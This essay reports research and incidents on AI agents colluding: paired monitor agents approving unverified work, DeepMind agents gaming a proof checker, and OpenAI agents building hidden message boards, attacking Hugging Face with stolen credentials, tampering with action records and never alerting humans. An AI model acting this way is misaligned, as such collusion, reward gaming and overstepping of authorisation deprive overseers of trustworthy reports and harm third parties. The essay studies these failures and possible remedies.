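### Approving work without the evidence

Two AI systems that check each other repeatedly can also drift into approving everything, even if neither faces shutdown. In *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang (2026) paired copies of a model for ten rounds of work. In each round, both agents completed a task, such as looking for a bug in code, then exchanged messages and judged each other's result. The rule was to approve a result only after receiving the partner's complete work log, and otherwise to reject it.

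Under this rule, honest agents had to reject every result, because they could send only about 1,000 characters per round and the average log had 5,289, according to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. But each verdict that matched the true quality of the work earned the pair 10 points, and 85 to 94 per cent of the work was correct. So after most honest rejections, the agents learned that they had judged wrongly and lost the points.

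Across ten models, pairs of agents approved each other's work without the logs at least once in 94 per cent of the ten-round sequences, and in 66 per cent of all rounds. In 79 per cent of the sequences, this became their normal practice. Approving work this way is collusion, even when the agents never discussed it.

Pairs arrived at this practice in three ways, and the most common way differed by model. In 90 per cent of Gemini 3.7 Flash's sequences, the two agents openly agreed to approve each other's work because the logs would not fit. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the most common route, at 62.5 per cent, was imitation, in which one agent approved without the log and earned the points, and its partner then relaxed its own standard. With Claude Opus 4.6, both agents decided separately to ignore the rule in 68 per cent of cases. This kind of agreement without discussion makes copies worrying as watchers,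 although here both copies also received the same discouraging feedback.

Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, traced how agents came to approve work without the log in the runs that Shi, Zhang and Yang had released. After each round, every agent wrote a private note that it could read later. Of 100 agents running on Qwen3.6-27B, 98 wrote a note that loosened the rule before they first approved work without the log. Agents that had been rejecting work approved the next piece 64 per cent of the time after such a note, compared with 11 per cent after other notes.

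Luo and colleagues also ran this model themselves. In the rounds where logs could not fit, 13 per cent of the work was faulty. The agents approved 72.5 per cent of all the work, and 10.5 per cent of their verdicts were approvals of faulty work. They therefore approved about four in five faulty results (10.5 out of 13) and about seven in ten sound ones (62 out of 87). The difference could be chance, since the sample had only 26 faulty results, but an approval clearly gave the principal no useful information about the work.

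### How far the rule was to blame

The design gave the agents a rule that was impossible to satisfy. Following it usually counted as an error, and approving was usually correct. Many careful people would also have handled this badly, perhaps by ignoring the rule, though ideally someone would have reported the problem to a manager. The 94 per cent rate under these conditions is not an estimate of how often AI monitors generally approve work without evidence.

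*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) used a version of the same game to separate these pressures, testing GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on finding bugs in code. In pairs that never received a reward, the two agents never both approved each other's work in any of ten rounds, so they understood the rule and followed it when doing so lost them no reward. Cahyono also told colluding pairs that complete logs would now fit, and gave one agent faulty work to present. The other agent wrongly approved only 2 of 135 of these results. The colluding agents had been approving work they could not check, which is less serious than approving work they knew was bad.

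But some agents accepted too little evidence when they had a choice. When Luo and colleagues let agents send logs of any length, Qwen3.6-27B still approved work without the complete log in 47.5 per cent of its verdicts. Part of that figure comes from a strict test that counted a log as missing if its formatting had changed. The figure was still 35 per cent under a looser test that compared only letters and digits.

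The reward cannot fully explain the collusion either, because pairs kept colluding after it ended. Cahyono saved each pair's history once the pair was colluding, then resumed it with one condition changed. When he told the agents that they would no longer receive rewards, GPT-6-Luna pairs still approved each other's unverified work in 56 per cent of rounds, Gemini pairs in 97 per cent and DeepSeek pairs in every round. He studied only pairs that had started colluding within ten rounds, so less willing pairs might have stopped more readily.

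When Shi, Zhang and Yang rewarded agents merely for approving, collusion by Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 72 per cent to zero, so the models were not simply pursuing points. Gemini apparently broke the rule only when it could justify doing so as serving the larger aim of judging the work correctly. A model that needs such a justification is safer than one that will do anything for a reward, but an agent under pressure to finish a task can often find a justification.

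The reward worked much like a side payment, except that it came from the principal. It was for accurate verdicts, but agents could also earn it without checking the work, as Bob could earn some of Ann's bonuses in Rahman's example. The work was nearly always right, so blind approval was usually accurate. An agent whose partner is right 87 per cent of the time can expect 8.7 points from approving blindly and 1.3 from rejecting blindly.

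A developer might try to fix this by punishing approvals of faulty work. Luo and colleagues calculated how large the punishment would have to be. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and approving faulty work loses an extra *λ*. If the partner is right with probability *p*, blind approval earns *p* − (1 − *p*)(1 + *λ*) on average, and rejection earns 1 − 2*p*. Approval remains the better choice as long as *λ* is less than (4*p* − 2)/(1 − *p*). If the partner is right 87 per cent of the time, the extra punishment must exceed about 11 points to change that, and at 95 per cent it must exceed 36. As with Rahman's payments for catching rare idleness, the amount has to grow as faults become rarer, so it is harder to keep better agents honest this way.

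### What ends it

A ruler who discovers two colluding officers would probably dismiss at least one of them. Cahyono tested this with AI agents by wiping one agent's memory, in effect replacing it with a newcomer. Without a reward, the newcomer always rejected unverified work, but the remaining agent still approved it in 56 to 99 per cent of its verdicts, depending on the model. While the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to approve as well. Pairs with one experienced colluder returned to collusion within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs for GPT-6-Luna and 13 of 15 for Gemini. When both agents were new, the figures were 2 of 15 and 4 of 15.

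Bringing in a different model did not prevent collusion. When a model from another company joined an experienced colluder, collusion resumed within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs. The two models did not need shared training, because the newcomer could learn from its own rewards that approving was to its advantage.

Cahyono deducted 10 points for each approval without a log and added a message naming the violation. Collusion fell to 19 per cent of rounds for GPT-6-Luna, but only to 82 per cent for DeepSeek and 86 per cent for Gemini. Without the message, the deduction made no significant difference.

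Wiping both agents' memories when the reward stopped ended collusion in every case. Removing only part of the record, such as the private notes or the past messages, usually did not end it. This supports Drexler's advice to start monitors afresh, as most monitors that read a single transcript already do. But an agent that works for weeks needs its memory, and wiping it does not help for long if the reward that caused the collusion continues.

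Luo and colleagues trained the behaviour out instead. They rewarded Qwen3.6-27B based on the evidence behind its verdicts. The model lost a point if it approved without the log, but had no penalty for rejecting without it. Once the log had arrived, the model gained a point for a correct verdict and lost one for a wrong verdict. They also rewarded the agents for doing their own tasks well, and a variant trained without this reward became worse at those tasks.

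Collusion fell from 65 to 1 per cent of rounds in ten task sequences held out of training, and the agents' own work hardly suffered. After most honest rejections, the trained agents still learned that they had judged wrongly, but they seldom acted on it. When paired with an untrained partner that approved freely, a trained agent approved without the log in only 8.5 per cent of its verdicts. The improvement was smaller when agents could send logs of any length, from 47.5 to 33 per cent by the strict test.

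The training depends on an outside check that the complete log arrived, which a simple program can do by comparing text. It is harder to check whether the agent then reads the log. If its partner is right 87 per cent of the time, an agent that waits for the log and approves without opening it would still earn an average of 0.74 points per verdict, while an agent that reads every line would earn at most 1.

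## Do AI agents report each other's wrongdoing?

The agents that approved each other's work without the logs had the job of checking it. Subordinates who have no such job also learn much of what a principal needs to know, like the brigadier, whose job was to command troops and who happened to hear the colonel grumble. Two large groups of AI agents were in his position in 2026. In an experiment at Google DeepMind, about a quarter of the agents raised the alarm when others cheated. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face, and investigators found none that had told a human.

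### A flaw in the proof checker

DeepMind's researchers wanted to see how a large group of agents collaborates and had not planned to test their honesty. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, they ran 100 agents on Gemini 3.1 Pro, each with a mathematician persona and its own closed computing environment. The agents had to prove 71 conjectures in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. The first agent to submit an accepted proof of a conjecture claimed it permanently.

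The agents could see a lot of each other's work. They shared a public message board and a library, and the system automatically added every accepted proof to the library. They could also write to each other privately and report bugs or concerns through a feedback system, which they believed reached the organisers. Their instructions were to collaborate and not to try to get around the checker. They were warned that any such attempt would earn nothing, but only the checker enforced this rule.

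In the first hour, the agents honestly proved 37 conjectures. Then one of them, prover-theta, got stuck and discovered that it could change what the symbols in a conjecture meant. This made the statement trivially true without changing its text, and the checker accepted the proof. Agents that looked in the library for good methods found this one and copied it, and some passed it on in private messages. Within about 27 minutes, agents had claimed all 34 remaining conjectures with false proofs.

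Nine of the 100 agents cheated without hesitation, and five more cheated after refusing at first. Another 24 raised the alarm, and 62 noticed nothing. Of the 38 agents that noticed, 63 per cent objected and 37 per cent cheated. If the colonel's fellow officers each behaved independently like these 38 agents, he would have about a 5 per cent chance of talking to three of them without any objecting.

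*Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes two of the whistleblowers. Prover-beta found the false proofs in the library after losing a difficult problem. It warned other agents privately, filed bug reports and eventually stopped working until somebody restored the system's integrity. Prover-rho tested the flaw and confirmed that it worked, but did not use it. It posted a warning on the public board, filed a report explaining the flaw, and left the simulation.

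Other agents called for a boycott, or demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheats and reopen the problems. Several worked out how to repair the checker, and suggested that it verify, in a separate environment, that a submission had proved the theorem the organisers set.

### Complaints that nobody read in time

None of this stopped the cheating. Kumari points out that the whistleblowers could not remove a false proof, block another agent or reopen a problem. Nobody read the feedback until the researchers did so after the experiment.

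The lack of any response also affected agents that had not yet cheated. One of the five that started cheating late had watched others submit false proofs without consequence, and correctly concluded that the threat in its instructions "now appears to be a bluff". Another saw that problems were running out and decided that it had to cheat faster.

A human reader may not have been quick enough. The exploit used up the remaining problems in less than the thirty minutes OpenAI gives its staff to rule out a false alarm. The organisers could have had the system suspend submissions automatically once several agents reported the same flaw. That would have been faster, but it would also have let a few mistaken or dishonest agents stop everybody's work.

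According to The Indian Express' *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?*, the DeepMind researchers favour penalties that increase with repeated or serious offences, and rules that the agents help to make. They took these ideas from Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources. People in those communities usually had to go on living with their neighbours, so penalties mattered to them. An agent that exists for ninety minutes has less to lose, unless the penalty affects the score it is working for.

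The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in separate runs, though the exact shares could vary. A more serious doubt is why the whistleblowers objected. One agent, prover-phi, thought the unsolved problems were a deliberate test of whether agents would cheat. If others suspected the same, some may have objected because they thought they were being watched.

### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

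OpenAI's agents were not supposed to be able to see each other. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reconstructed what the agents did from their messages and transcripts.

Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. About 95 per cent of the agents that later took part in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

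An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs in ExploitGym could not be broken into through the specified weakness, though the benchmark's developers had not intended this. Agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. Some noticed traces of other agents in a software store they all used, and found they could leave messages there. More than fifty agents were using the main message board within hours, and about 1,200 used it over the next five days, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.

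OpenAI had erased an earlier board days before. Heavy agent traffic had caused an outage on 4 July, which led to a security investigation. Two days later, OpenAI replaced the software store and wiped its contents. By the evening of 8 July, newly launched agents had created two more boards, and the agent that started the second did not know about the first. The wipe did not help for long because the new agents still had impossible tasks and a shared place to write.

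Being copies seems to have made communication easier. Agents often understood very short messages with almost no context, perhaps because the same or similar models were working on the same or similar tasks. Two agents also independently came up with the idea of a personal mailbox. But the agents still needed the board for anything complicated. They divided up work on it, argued about who was in charge, and eventually began signing important messages because some agents worried about impostors.

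The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI ran no such check, so they could have submitted the flags as soon as they worked out a way to produce them, which took only hours from when they started the board. Their belief that they were being watched did not deter them, and hundreds of agents instead spent days trying to find out how the nonexistent check worked and how to defeat it.

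This search led to the attack on Hugging Face, where agents hoped to find records that would reveal something about the scorer. After one agent showed that a way in worked, participation on the board rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than nine in ten joined, though some may have participated only briefly. In all, about 700 agents took part.

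### Why they joined

The investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or infrastructure that agents could share | 66 |
| Exploring because the opportunity was there | 44 |
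| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels carefully. Many agents had only a vague idea of how the attack would help them and hoped to find something interesting to share.

The figure of 21 for helping others seems low considering what agents on the board did for each other. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own task so that the rest could learn from the result. Others looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to volunteer. One agent promised to take part, then tried to put it off. After a recruiter told it that the information would save hundreds of others, it decided that fairness required it to go ahead.

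In the experiments Kahn described, the models that inflated a grade to prevent a shutdown did most for partners they had worked well with, whereas these agents took risks for hundreds of strangers. But they were not entirely selfless. Many volunteers thought they had little to lose, because they believed they had already spoiled their own chances by seeing the flag. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment prepared to run it but backed out minutes before its turn, because it judged the danger to its own task too great.

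According to one researcher, the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. This could explain why they accepted assignments from strangers so readily. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so this explanation is a guess.

### Doubts, but no reports

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised it to attack only its assigned target. Another acknowledged the same limit but carried on, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it".

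Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that realised another agent had probably uploaded harmful data to Hugging Face, judged this to be malicious, and refused to take part. A second agent had the access to restart or delete some of Hugging Face's machines. It chose not to for ethical reasons, but kept using credentials it had no right to use.

A third agent wanted to email the owner of a restricted dataset to ask for access, using email credentials it had found on a hijacked machine. It asked the board for permission first. An agent called 38148C vetoed the plan because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the third agent obeyed. 38148C had found the Hugging Face credentials, and it developed the first way in either before or after this veto. The agents could restrain one another, but they were enforcing the board's standards of conduct, which allowed the attack.

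An objection may also have no effect if the agent that raises it then gives in. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, in which a subagent (an agent working for another agent) warned against weakening a safeguard and then helped weaken it.

A search of all the Hugging Face transcripts found between three and six agents that considered telling a human what other agents were doing, but none did. One found exposed credentials and decided that reporting them was not its task. Another recognised a serious security breach and wondered whom it could notify, but there was no user in its conversation. None of these agents looked for another way to reach a person.

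Some agents took their concerns to the board instead. One saw a private key that another agent had presumably put in some logs, and asked the board for urgent containment.

If each of the 700 attackers had independently had a 1 per cent chance of alerting a person, the chance that none of them would do so would have been 0.99^700, or less than one in a thousand. So either each agent's chance was much smaller than 1 per cent, or the agents' decisions were so alike that it hardly mattered how many of them knew. A human conspiracy of 700 people would be very unlikely to stay secret for long, and this difference is a reason to doubt that large numbers of agents will expose a plot.

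The agents do not seem to have worried about informers either. They discussed their plans on a board that any agent who found it could read. One considered keeping a method to itself, but its concern was that if many agents used the method, somebody would fix the weakness it relied on.

### When the investigator is a copy of a suspect

The finding that no agent told a human rests largely on searches by GPT-5.6 Sol, which read roughly 1,300 transcripts for the investigators. At least 122 of those transcripts came from copies of the same model.

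Sol missed a good deal of the tampering. One search for agents that had successfully tampered with the record of their own actions found 96, but the investigators discovered several other cases, including one involving the agent that started the main board. They think Sol missed these mostly because the tampering was complicated and hard to follow. An earlier, more general search for deception had not picked up this kind of tampering at all.

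Other mistakes looked more like leniency. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. When the investigators asked another copy of Sol to review the case, it replied that the first copy might have overstated the problem, because the agent had approval from the board. It treated this approval as an excuse even though it came from fellow attackers.

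Wijk and colleagues did not catch Sol lying, and they had no specific evidence that either copy had deliberately played down the deception. But they were not confident they would have noticed a lie. Sol's copies had taken part in the attack, and the investigators worried that reading so much about agents colluding might make Sol more inclined to collude. They tried to check its work by hand, but the messages were hard to understand without much context, and Sol had produced more than a thousand pages of analysis.

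I don't think these errors show that Sol was protecting its own copies. Most of the transcripts came from the other model, so Sol was lenient with that model too. It may tend to accept whatever account it is given. To find out whether Sol favours its copies, researchers would have to compare how often it misses the same kind of misconduct in its own transcripts and in the other model's. They could also give the material to a model from another company, or insert transcripts whose contents they already know, much as Ann took money from her own till to test Bob.

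Leniency is also unlikely to have made Sol overlook an agent that contacted a human, because mentioning a whistleblower would make the agents look good. Sol could still have missed one by accident, as it missed the tampering, so the figure of three to six agents that considered contacting a human may be too low.

### What could explain the difference

The two groups are not quite comparable. DeepMind's figures include all 100 agents, most of which never knew about the cheating. Agents usually found OpenAI's board because they were already looking for a way to cheat, so the more scrupulous ones were probably missing from it. The 700 attackers were a small part of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched, quite possibly a smaller share than DeepMind's 14 per cent, but many of the others may never have had a chance to join. About 1,200 agents saw the board, and hardly any of them thought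 of telling a person.

DeepMind's agents had an official place to complain, while OpenAI's agents apparently knew of none. This helps explain why the few OpenAI agents that considered reporting gave up. It does not explain why so few considered it, unless agents get the idea from instructions that mention a complaints channel. It also does not explain why OpenAI's agents didn't protest openly. DeepMind's whistleblowers also condemned the cheats on the public board and in private messages, and OpenAI's agents could have used their own board in the same way.

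The wording of the rules probably mattered less. Both groups of agents had instructions saying that cheating would earn them nothing, and some in each group cheated anyway. But their roles differed. DeepMind asked its agents to behave like mathematicians at a research conference, where a false proof is a disgrace. OpenAI's agents had instructions to break into software, so breaking into more of it may have seemed a smaller step.

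I give the most weight to what the agents stood to gain or lose. When a DeepMind agent cheated, it took a problem away from everyone else, so an honest agent had a reason to expose it, just as a security service has a reason to expose a disloyal rival. On OpenAI's board, one agent's success took nothing from the others, and a general method of cheating would have helped them all. Reporting it would have ended their best hope of passing an impossible task. To work, a reward for informing would have had to outweigh that hope.

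Rivalry cannot be the whole explanation, though. It also led some of DeepMind's agents to cheat, because they saw the problems disappearing. And prover-beta and prover-rho did not behave like competitors trying to win, since one stopped work and the other left. They may have objected simply because other agents were cheating.

The models were different too. OpenAI called its research model the "highly persistent internal model", and an agent that is unusually reluctant to give up may be unusually willing to cheat when a task is impossible. But copies of GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, so the behaviour was not confined to an experimental model. The two companies also train their models differently, and the two cases don't show how much the behaviour depended on training and how much on the situation.

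A fairly cheap experiment could test whether whistleblowing depends on rivalry between agents or on access to a feedback system. Researchers could give one model the DeepMind problems again but let any number of agents earn credit for the same conjecture, so that cheating no longer hurt other agents. They could also remove the feedback system in half of the runs. If agents stopped reporting when the rivalry was removed, developers would know not to expect reports from agents that benefit from each other's misconduct. If agents stopped reporting when the feedback system was removed, the remedy would be much easier, because developers could provide one.

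The DeepMind researchers argue, according to The Indian Express, that taking away agents' legitimate channels only encourages them to create unmonitored ones, and that developers should provide channels they can monitor. OpenAI's agents built several boards while they were supposed to be isolated, which supports the first claim. However, agents at DeepMind also learned how to cheat from the open library, and Kofman and Lawarrée's scheme for keeping auditors honest works only if the auditors cannot talk to each other.

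These recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because seeing another agent's work is different from being able to bargain with it. Prover-beta needed access to the library to discover the false proofs, but it did not need to exchange messages with prover-theta. A developer could let agents inspect each other's work, restrict what they can say to each other, and give each one a private channel to someone who reads the reports and can act on them. The agent that could find no user to notify would then have had someone to tell. The channel would not have helped with the hundreds of agents that never thought of telling anyone, unless its existence had prompted them to.
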